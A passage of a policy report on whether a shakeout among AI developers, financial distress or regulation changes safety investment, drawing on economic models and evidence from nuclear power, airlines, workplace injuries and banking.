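Friedman warns that a failed developer's staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. Whoever acquires them may also have no obligation to keep the failed developer's safety promises.

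### How Tsoy models competition on safety

A shakeout would leave dissatisfied customers with fewer developers to switch to. Suppose each developer independently has a one-in-three chance of meeting a hospital's safety standard. The chance that at least one meets it is 91% with six developers and 70% with three. A survivor that knows its customers have no better alternative has less reason to improve.

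*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this kind of competition mathematically. It assumes that one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the same chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, for example by collecting more data.

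They act in this order, and each of them anticipates the later steps:

1. The provider enters the market and decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much extra safety training to pay for.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

A client's safety level, *s*, is the amount of useful safety data behind its version of the model. Accidents cost the client *b*/*s*^β for every unit it sells. The learning exponent, β, measures how quickly data reduces accidents. When β is 1, doubling the data halves them. Each unit of data costs λ.

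The client also needs to know how much profit it loses when its cost per unit sold rises. Tsoy calls this sensitivity *A*. The client then chooses the safety level that minimises *Ab*/*s*^β + λ*s*, the profit it loses to accidents plus the price of the data. The best level is the one at which the last unit of data saves exactly what it costs:

*s* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

This level applies to a client that buys some safety training itself. A larger contribution from the provider only reduces how much the client has to buy.

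Competition affects the safety level through *A*. Let *m* be the number of clients and *q* the amount each one sells. Substitutability, γ, is close to 0 when customers see the clients' products as unrelated and close to 1 when they see them as interchangeable. Tsoy's formula is:

*A* = 2*q*(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(*m* − 1)))

Each client sells an amount *q* proportional to 1/(2 + γ(*m* − 1)), so it sells more when it has fewer rivals.

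### From six firms to three in Tsoy's model

Suppose the products are close substitutes, with γ at 0.8, and the learning exponent is 1. For simplicity, this example leaves out the provider's contribution to safety. As the number of clients, *m*, varies, *A* is proportional to (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 + γ(*m* − 1))². That expression equals 5.2/36, or 0.144, for six clients and 2.8/12.96, or 0.216, for three.

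*A* is therefore about 1.50 times as large with three clients. Since β is 1, the safety level depends on the square root of *A*, so each client's level rises by about 22%. But there are half as many clients, so their total investment falls by about 39%.

Each remaining client sells two-thirds more than before, so a safer product saves it money on more sales. But its incentive to lower costs is about 10% weaker per sale, because it has fewer rivals to take customers from. With these numbers, the extra sales have a larger effect than the weaker incentive.

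Tsoy also calculates what the clients would invest if they coordinated to maximise the industry's total profit. As in Schinkel and Spiegel's model, they would invest less, because they would no longer count customers won from each other as a gain. *A* would be smaller by a factor of (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ), which is 2.33 for three clients. The square root of 2.33 is 1.53, so three rivals invest about 53% more than they would if they coordinated.

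| | Safety investment per client | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Six rivals | 100 | 600 |
| Three rivals | 122 | 367 |
| Three that coordinate | 80 | 240 |

The example only partly supports the pessimists. Total safety spending falls a lot, but each firm's safety training benefits only its own product, so the lost spending wasn't making the other products safer. Accidents per sale fall by 18% when six rivals become three. The total would matter more if the firms shared what they learned. If the three survivors coordinated their investments, however, each product would be less safe, with 25% more accidents per sale than with six rivals.

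Three rivals in this example even invest slightly more in safety than would maximise the combined gains of customers and firms. But that measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers, so it doesn't show that the firms invest too much.

The provider's safety training improves the model for every client, so each dollar it invests does more good when it has more clients. But it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees, and those fees give it only part of the benefit. Together, the clients would be willing to pay for more training, but each one bargains alone, so the provider may invest too little.

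Losing clients gives the provider less reason to invest in safety. If the remaining clients already buy some safety training of their own, they buy more to make up the difference. But if they were relying entirely on the provider, their products can become less safe.

### Applying Tsoy's model to AI developers

The firms that go from six to three in the example are clients, such as travel agencies, whereas a frontier developer corresponds to the provider. Tsoy also outlines a version with several providers, in which switching is costly for clients. In that version, competition between providers lowers their fees but doesn't change safety investment. Read literally, the model implies that a shakeout among developers would have little effect on safety investment.

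The 22% and 39% figures apply to developers only by analogy. The analogy has some appeal because developers also compete for customers and can lose them after an accident. But the model covers frequent, fairly small errors, such as offensive replies or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have less reason to pay to prevent.

The main model also doesn't include firms leaving the market. It compares a six-firm market with a three-firm one and leaves out the price war in between, when firms might run out of cash or gamble. Tsoy briefly considers what would happen if a firm could drive out a rival by investing enough in safety to lower its own costs. Some firms might then invest just enough to drive out a rival, while those that left would invest nothing.

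### Survivors that still race

A shakeout may also leave enough developers for the race to continue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each gains from finishing early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The race covers the same 18 months of AI progress as Gan's compute-allocation model. In the model, a common limit on research would stretch the race to 69 months and lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

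The 18 months and the 75% are Gan's assumptions. In the main version of the model, adding developers makes each one race harder, so Gan's results favour a shakeout if only the number of developers is considered. But three developers are still enough for a dangerous race. Larger safety budgets are a poor substitute for restraint in this model, because even if all three had to devote 25% of their compute to safety, the risk would fall only to 54%.

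Two developers might not slow down either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. Both lose all future profits if a disaster happens. According to Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Slowing down is harder to sustain when they can hide their capabilities from each other.

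Having fewer models can also make each one more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that when hospitals, banks and schools all rely on the same model, a single fault can affect all of them. A survivor that takes over its failed rivals' customers would therefore need to spend more on safety just to keep up with the harm its mistakes could do.

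## The case that law and inspection matter more than the number of firms

Both arguments so far assume that developers decide how much to spend on safety. If a regulator, an insurer or an inspector decides instead, the number of developers may matter much less.

Suppose a developer can't release a model without a $20 million test. It will pay for the test if it expects $500 million of profit from the model, and it would still pay if more rivals meant it might expect only $250 million. If the test were optional, the developer would pay only if the test saved it more than $20 million in accident costs. But other people bear most of the cost of a serious accident, however many rivals the developer has.

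On this view, firms will spend on safety if someone makes them, whether the market has many firms or few, and neither kind of market guarantees that spending otherwise. Enforcement would be hardest in a price war. A developer that expected less than $20 million of profit from its model would have to abandon the model or cheat on the test, so inspectors would need to be most rigorous when developers were most tempted to cheat.

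### Reactors that changed hands

American nuclear power is a useful test because ownership and pricing changed sharply while inspection stayed strict. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned all the power reactors. Few utilities had more than one or two, and their returns depended little on how efficiently they ran them. Then many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the 103 reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power.

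When utilities sold nuclear reactors, some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected better management. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those the utilities kept, using measures that included fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Suppose fires fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. Under this method, two of the four fires avoided each year at the sold reactors would be attributed to the sales, because the other two would probably have been avoided anyway.

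Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. Hausman's *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), a summary for general readers, is a little more cautious, concluding that safety didn't get worse and may have improved. Its explanation is that plant managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million of sales each day it is shut.

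These results count against the idea that profit-seeking owners and market prices must make a dangerous industry less safe. They don't show how much inspection contributed, because the same federal regulator inspected both groups of reactors. The sales also left large owners with more of the reactors, so the same evidence could support the view that fewer firms are safer. And the buyers were expanding, not trying to avoid bankruptcy. Small incidents that interrupt electricity sales also differ from a rare meltdown, which an owner might never experience even if it skimped on precautions.

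AI developers can lose sales after a safety failure too, if someone has the power to stop them selling. The US export controls that restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a reported jailbreak, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). If a regulator had stopped all of Anthropic's sales for the 18 days those controls lasted, the company would have lost about $3.3 billion of revenue at its third-quarter pace, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

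### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. They help write its performance standards and commit to meeting them. INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to judge each plant.

INPO's reviews are private and highly critical, and top executives from every nuclear station take part, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of a utility with a nuclear plant, called the involvement of chief executives the key to INPO's success. A plant manager can dismiss a bad report from a distant official more easily than one from colleagues who run similar reactors.

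INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, according to Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power who much prefers INPO to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO can't fine anyone itself, but it has a good deal of power because plants need insurance and the NRC can shut them down.

Operators accept all this because an accident at one plant hurts the rest. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as the reason operators committed to INPO. After Three Mile Island, they could expect another accident to turn the public and Congress against every reactor in the country.

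Nuclear reactor owners also insure each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, private insurance pays first after an accident, and then all the reactor owners contribute. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with a different owner, and every owner must pay $100 million after an accident at any of them. An owner that lowers its own chance of an accident by one percentage point would save the group $100 million on average, but itself only $1 million.

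Equal payments therefore reward an owner very little for its own care, but they give it a reason to worry about the other 99 reactors, and INPO lets it act on that worry. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated that the law would produce more safety if owners of riskier reactors paid more.

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors were running about 60% of the time. In the three years to 2010 they ran more than 90%, Claims Journal reports, and the head of the industry's lobby group gave INPO some of the credit. But running time is only a rough sign of safety, and federal regulation also changed after the accident.

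The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is some of the best evidence that good inspection doesn't depend on having very few firms. INPO began when dozens of utilities owned reactors, and it still had 27 members when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described it.

AI developers would find it harder to copy the utilities' practice of showing each other how they worked. Most utilities served their own regions in 1979, so they lost little by sharing, and their regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. Outside evaluators, such as those in Amodei's proposal, could solve the secrecy problem, but somebody would still have to pay them during a price war.

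### What AI rules require at the end of 2026

No current rule sets how much a developer must spend on safety. The table compares three existing rules or commitments, one voluntary US review, and one proposal.

| | Minimum spending | Testing | Disclosure | Hold over a developer near bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Required for the most capable models | Safety documents and serious incidents, to regulators | Fairly strong, if regulators order models off the market |
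| California's law | None | Developer chooses | Safety plan, model reports and serious incidents | Weak |
| White House model review | None | Voluntary | Voluntary previews for the government | Weak, because it can decline |
| White House accord | None | Internal checks and outside audits | No public audit results | Weak, because there are no penalties |
| Hassabis's standards body | None, but encourages research spending | Tests before release | Encourages technical reports | Depends on whether a model needs its approval |

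The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal minimum for testing. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the serious risks they find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the pace of its third-quarter revenue. It can also have a model withdrawn from the European market.

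A ban works better than a fine against a company that is nearly bankrupt. In the earlier example of a developer that owes $1.2 billion, the owners get $400 million if they release a model untested and no accident happens, and nothing if they test it first. Even a $300 million fine for skipping the test wouldn't change their choice. If the law banned the sale of untested models, they would have to run the test before they could sell the model.

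California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they decide what the plan contains. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A price war could therefore exempt a developer from those duties by pushing its revenue below that threshold.

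The White House has mostly asked for cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the details in August but hadn't published them in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

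At the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026) described part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

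Federal law may soon go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Such a licence would bind developers equally, whether rich or poor. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

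In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The body would test frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). A technology executive quoted in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) thinks INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body, would be a better model, because AI developers, like nuclear operators, share the risk of a catastrophe.

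### What a required safety budget might achieve

None of these rules sets a minimum for safety research, but Gan's compute-allocation model suggests what a minimum might do. It starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. At full speed, the developer has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI over the scenario's 18 months.

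A regulator can move compute into safety research as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months and no advance in capability arrives more than a year late. Gan measures services by an index that rises with the square root of the compute customers get, so each further cut of the same size reduces services by more than the one before.

Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the danger at any moment by *e*^(−*S*). A year of research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which reduces all later danger by 64%. Knowledge gained early therefore protects more of the period. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period.

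Extra safety compute delays new capabilities only if it comes from capability research rather than from customers. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the danger by about 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also postpones the end of the project, when the developer could use its research compute to serve customers.

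The harm from that delay depends on how much of the handed-over compute customers could use. Suppose customers have 35.2% of compute while the rule applies. If they could use 95% once the rule ends, their services would jump by 64%, so a delay would do a lot of harm and the compute for the extra safety research should come from customers. If they could use only 45%, the jump would be 13%, and some of the compute should come from capability research too. Taking compute from either source does equal harm when the jump is 34%, which happens when customers can use 63.5% of compute after the rule ends.

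With customers paying, the regulator can raise safety research's share of compute to 14.8% throughout, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending early lowers it further, to 51% under the best schedule Gan found, which starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability.

If the chance starts at 25%, the same rule lowers it to 14%. That is a much smaller fall in percentage points than the one from 75% to 51%, but the rule cuts *H* by about 49% in both cases, removing about half of the danger.

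The 49% depends mainly on how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and assumes that a year's pause for safety research would have the same effect. The 49% also depends on the danger ending once AI surpasses the top human experts. In a version where the danger continues, devoting a constant share to safety within the same budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

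The choice between the two sources depends on other assumptions. If research already takes more than 64% of total compute, it is the better source of compute, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Although that figure includes free users and internal use, Gan favours slowing capability research over rationing customers further because of it.

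Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the split. But a developer in a price war could save a lot of money by relabelling capability research as safety research.

### A common rule compared with fewer developers

The compute-allocation model includes only one developer, so it can't compare a law with a shakeout, but Gan's racing model can. In the table, each developer devotes 5% of its compute to safety unless the row gives another figure.

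| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two developers race | 53% |
| Three developers race | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 81% |
| Three race, but each must devote 25% of compute to safety | 54% |
| One of three limits its research | 57% |
| All developers limit their research | 6% |

In Gan's model, a large compulsory safety budget reduces risk about as much as removing one of three rivals. The benefit is limited because developers respond by racing harder, raising research from 50% of compute to 75%. Limiting everyone's research reduces risk far more. The number of developers then makes no difference, partly because Gan assumes that adding a developer doesn't by itself add danger. If every developer does as much research as the limit allows and also devotes 25% of compute to safety, the risk falls to about 4%.

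The limit would also nearly halt capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of compute. If the rule could delay the finish by only a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. That is still lower than in any other row of the table, and it is easier to imagine a government requiring such a delay. The White House accord puts no limit on research, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before.

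A national rule can increase the risk of catastrophe if it leaves foreign rivals free to race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both race. Making the leader's researchers use older models raises that chance to 87%, and capping the leader's own risk raises it to 97%. Both rules make the leader's own projects safer, but the follower contributes much more of the danger. A rule that holds research to 5% of compute and raises safety to 25% lowers the total risk to 41%. So a government would need to choose the rule carefully as well as enforce it.

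### Whether large developers would write the rules for themselves

Critics of AI regulation argue that large developers will shape the rules to exclude cheaper rivals. Suppose a rule requires $50 million of tests and paperwork for every model. That is 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget, but if bringing an open-weight model up to the previous frontier costs about $40 million, as Matsuoka estimates, the rule would more than double that cost. The rule would then cause some of the exits in a shakeout, and the surviving firms could charge more without being any safer.

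The critics have a good example in the White House review. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the unpublished framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A left-right coalition wanted the government to publish the framework. One critic of Hassabis's proposal, quoted by 葉, expects its standards to reflect the interests of the companies it would regulate, because member companies tend to dominate working groups.

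Industry influence can also weaken inspection for everyone. The US aviation regulator let Boeing do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other.

Supporters of regulation can reply that rules need not apply to every model. The EU and California reserve their strictest duties for the most capable models or largest developers. The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Hassabis wants independent experts and representatives of open-source developers in his standards body.

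Exempting models from testing because they are cheap or open can also let untested models undercut tested ones. A model may be cheap because it is less capable or because its developer skipped the tests. If the exemption covers both, the price war puts more pressure on the developers that obey the rules. A published threshold for dangerous capabilities, applied to everyone, would avoid this. Small developers could pay for the tests in proportion to their revenue, and larger ones could cover the rest.

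## Whether firms in financial trouble cut safety

Airlines are a good test of whether a shortage of money makes a firm less safe. Their accidents are hard to hide, investigators publish the causes, and US airlines have to disclose their finances. Starting in 1978, the US government also stopped controlling fares and routes, which led to price wars, bankruptcies and mergers.

### Airline profits and accidents

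Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margins because accidents cost money, so a comparison with the same year's profits could have confused cause and effect. The study also controlled for flight length, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and year-to-year changes that affected every airline.

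An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in this sample, had about 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it probably doesn't just reflect some managers being better at both profits and safety.

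The effect differed by airline size. The table shows what Rose's estimates imply if an airline's margin falls by 10 points. Incidents are hazards that didn't end in an accident, such as near misses. The incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

| | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Small airlines | 23% to 32% more | 51% to 130% more |
| Medium airlines | 4% to 20% more | 21% to 31% more |
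| Large airlines | Between 2% fewer and 7% more | 7% to 13% fewer |

The differences in the accident column could be due to chance, but those in the incident column are too large for that. Rose suggests that inspectors may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year. The odd result for large airlines may reflect differences in reporting, since an airline that takes safety seriously may report more of its incidents.

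The main weakness is the age of the data. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, points out that three-quarters of it comes from before deregulation, when bankruptcies were rare. Richer airlines may have bought safer jets sooner in the 1960s and 1970s. That would be an effect of money on safety, but a different one from skimping on maintenance during a price war. The incident data is less reliable but more relevant here, because it all comes from after deregulation.

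### Why the industry's record didn't get worse

Flying did not become more dangerous after airline deregulation, at least at first, although it should have if low profits cause accidents. Rose (1987) found in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* that accidents per departure fell by about 6% a year between 1955 and 1986, and that the number of accidents after deregulation was about 30% below its long-term trend. Rose also found no link between industry-wide profits and the accident rate.

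The later record is less clear. Savage, with data up to 1996, found that deaths per passenger mile kept falling but accidents per departure had been flat since 1980. Savage thinks the accident rate levelled off because safety technology had stopped improving much, and doubts that deregulation was to blame. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used a longer run of data and found that accidents per departure had been rising since 1978.

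Rose's result for individual airlines can be true even if no effect is visible in the industry's accident rate, because struggling airlines operate only a small share of flights. Savage estimates that airlines recently in bankruptcy protection operated about 12% of departures in the 1990s. Rose's estimates imply that an airline with a margin far below average has about 15% more accidents. Together, these figures imply an increase of less than 2% in the industry's accident rate, which is too small to see because the rate varies so much from year to year. Savage estimates that the increase amounts to about 2.5 extra deaths a year.

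Savage also suggests that safety is partly a stock that an airline builds up in good years. If it has hired experienced pilots, trained them well and bought new aircraft, it can cut training and maintenance for a while before accidents increase. By then it may have merged with a rival or closed. Savage thinks the US was lucky that no airline about to leave the market had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s.

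Pilots noticed financial pressure. In a 1986 survey by their union, 10% said their airline frequently pressed them to fly when required equipment was out of order, and another 40% said it sometimes did. About half thought their aircraft had too many overdue repairs. A union has its own reasons to criticise deregulation, but pilots at airlines that had lost money were more likely to say that deregulation had harmed safety.

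The government inspected airlines less thoroughly during the same years. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of government inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. Officials spent so much time approving new airlines that they left most routine inspections undone. The accident record shows no obvious harm from the reduced inspection, but Savage doubts anyone will ever know how close the country came to such harm.

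### Profit targets and bankruptcy

Financial pressure may be most dangerous at firms that are far from bankruptcy. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents.

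Madsen's explanation is that people take risks, often without realising it, to meet a goal that is almost within reach. An airline that has already missed its target by a wide margin has less reason to do so. The finding contradicts the view that less profit always means less safety, and Madsen thinks it may explain why earlier studies disagreed. The main weakness is that Madsen estimated each airline's target from its recent performance, and its managers may have been aiming for something else.

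Outside aviation, Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel similarly found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that workplace injuries were more common at firms that met or only just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts. This could matter for AI developers that list their shares, because they have to meet investors' expectations every quarter even if they have plenty of cash.

Financial distress and bankruptcy can also have different effects. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013), Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios measured how often US airlines lost or delayed baggage and how often their flights were late. Service got worse when an airline was in financial distress but improved in bankruptcy. Ohlrogge similarly found that polluters improved after filing for bankruptcy. A US airline can keep flying in bankruptcy while the court holds off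 its creditors, which partly eases its cash shortage. Late baggage is not a safety problem, though, and passengers notice it much sooner than poor maintenance.

Some struggling airlines are more careful when a danger becomes obvious. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes research on how airlines responded to an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, the less profitable increased their aircraft sales by 55% and the more profitable by 29%, as they replaced models that seemed less safe. The researchers think weaker airlines reacted more strongly because another accident or a scandal could have put them out of business. Selling aircraft also raises cash, so safety may not have been the only reason for the sales.

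The INSEAD researchers accept that safety records usually get worse when margins are low. They suggest that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. In AI, a financially weak developer might likewise skip testing that could have prevented a public failure, then withdraw the model quickly after the failure occurs.

### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

There are few airlines, so a much larger study of American workplaces is useful. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) used government injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms. They compared each workplace with itself in other years and allowed for changes in its industry and state.

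When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical difference in the sample, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. The average workplace in the sample had about 15 injuries a year, so this amounts to roughly four extra injuries every five years. The effect is modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much government inspections that end in a penalty reduce injuries.

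Injuries rose after debt rose but were unrelated to debt in later years, so the cost of the injuries probably didn't cause the debt. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw don't regard this as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. A firm might borrow because of some other change that also makes its workplaces more dangerous.

To get closer to the cause, they looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

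- In 2004, Congress let firms bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, which gave firms with such profits extra cash.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, so firms with a lot of debt about to fall due suddenly needed cash.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008 and then fell sharply. This changed how much money oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

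In all three tests, Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces whose owners gained or lost cash with similar ones whose owners didn't. The results broadly agreed. A typical increase in a firm's cash flow reduced injuries by about 8% to 12%, and the effect was stronger at firms with more debt. The oil test is the weakest of the three because it covers only 19 companies. Unknown differences between the matched workplaces could explain any one result, but they are unlikely to explain all three.

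The injuries also seem to have harmed the firms themselves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a firm with a typically higher injury rate was worth about 6% less, although something else may have lowered its value. If firms short of cash cut safety work that would have paid for itself, they would presumably be even quicker to cut work that mainly protects outsiders.

Creditors may not stop firms in financial trouble from cutting safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that when firms broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders more power over them, the lenders' pressure to cut costs made workplaces less safe. Lenders might also press an AI developer to cut spending on testing.

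An older study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking a rule. Inspectors who only check whether an AI developer has completed the required tests could miss such cuts.

Profitable firms can also cut costs at the expense of safety. In 2005, when BP was making very large profits, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The refinery still had to meet a budget. Cohn and Wardlaw report that federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to reduce costs, not to replace a worn valve.

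### Competition and risk in banking

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks take more risk. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) tried to explain why so many American banks failed in the 1980s after decades of stability. For much of that stable period, laws had limited where banks could open branches and who could compete with them, which made a banking licence valuable. As competition increased, licences lost value, so banks had less to lose by failing. Deposit insurance also meant that most depositors had no reason to care how much risk their bank took.

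Keeley estimated franchise value by comparing the market value of large American banking groups with the book value of their assets. Groups with a higher ratio held more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors thought them safer. But share prices reflect risk as well as competition, which weakens the measure. If investors notice that a bank is in danger, its market value falls, even if competition did not cause the danger.

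John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) by looking at how borrowers behave. A bank with few rivals can charge more for loans, so a business that borrows from it has to earn more to make a profit after paying interest. The business may then choose a riskier project, because it keeps the gain if the project succeeds and the bank bears part of the loss if it fails. More competition would lower interest rates and make borrowers more careful, which would make banks safer.

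Both effects can occur. In *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added that lower interest rates also shrink the income from repaid loans, which banks use to cover losses on the others. In their model, going from one bank to a few can reduce the risk of failure, but adding more eventually increases it.

Later tests mostly support Keeley. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (2009), by Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss, compared 8,235 banks in 23 rich countries. Banks with more market power had somewhat riskier loans, as Boyd and De Nicoló predicted, but they were safer overall, partly because they held more capital. But a well-run bank with low costs can look as if it has market power, so such comparisons can't prove that competition caused the difference in safety.

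*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017), by Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin, comes closer to an experiment. American states opened their markets to banks from other states at different times, so some banks faced new competition years before others. When competition increased, banks took more risk, and their profits and franchise value fell.

Keeley's argument applies more easily to AI than Boyd and De Nicoló's does. Like a bank, an AI developer has future profits that a price war can destroy, but it doesn't depend on its customers to repay loans. However, the bank studies measure the risk that a bank will fail, and an AI developer could endanger the public without risking its own survival.

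### Whether rescues encourage risk

A rescue keeps a firm in business and may restore some of its franchise value, which should make it more careful. But expecting a rescue creates moral hazard. German banks provide good evidence on this because they have had several kinds of protection.

Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied every German bank that received emergency capital or left the market in distress between 1995 and 2006. Risky banks need more rescues anyway, so to test whether expecting a rescue makes banks riskier, Dam and Koetter used differences in regional politics that changed the chance of a rescue but, they argue, did not otherwise affect a bank's risk. A two-standard-deviation increase in the expected chance of a rescue raised a bank's probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

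That is an increase of more than 40%. The result depends on the assumption about politics, which could fail if local politicians also pressed banks to make bad loans. Dam and Koetter also had to estimate what banks expected, because nobody had asked the bankers directly.

Removing a guarantee seems to have had the opposite effect. In 2001, after a lawsuit, German savings banks lost the government guarantees that had protected their creditors. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) followed these banks from 1996 to 2006 and found that they took less risk afterwards. Local governments own most of these banks, so a private company's owners might react differently.

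Lenders also become less watchful when they expect a rescue. If they fear losses, the price of a company's bonds should fall when its shares do. Hett and Schmidt found that this connection weakened after the US government helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed later that year. The change was largest at investment banks and big financial institutions, with no comparable change at non-financial firms. AI developers are non-financial firms, so lenders may not expect a government to rescue them, unless it had already rescued one, or there were so few left that it couldn't do without them.

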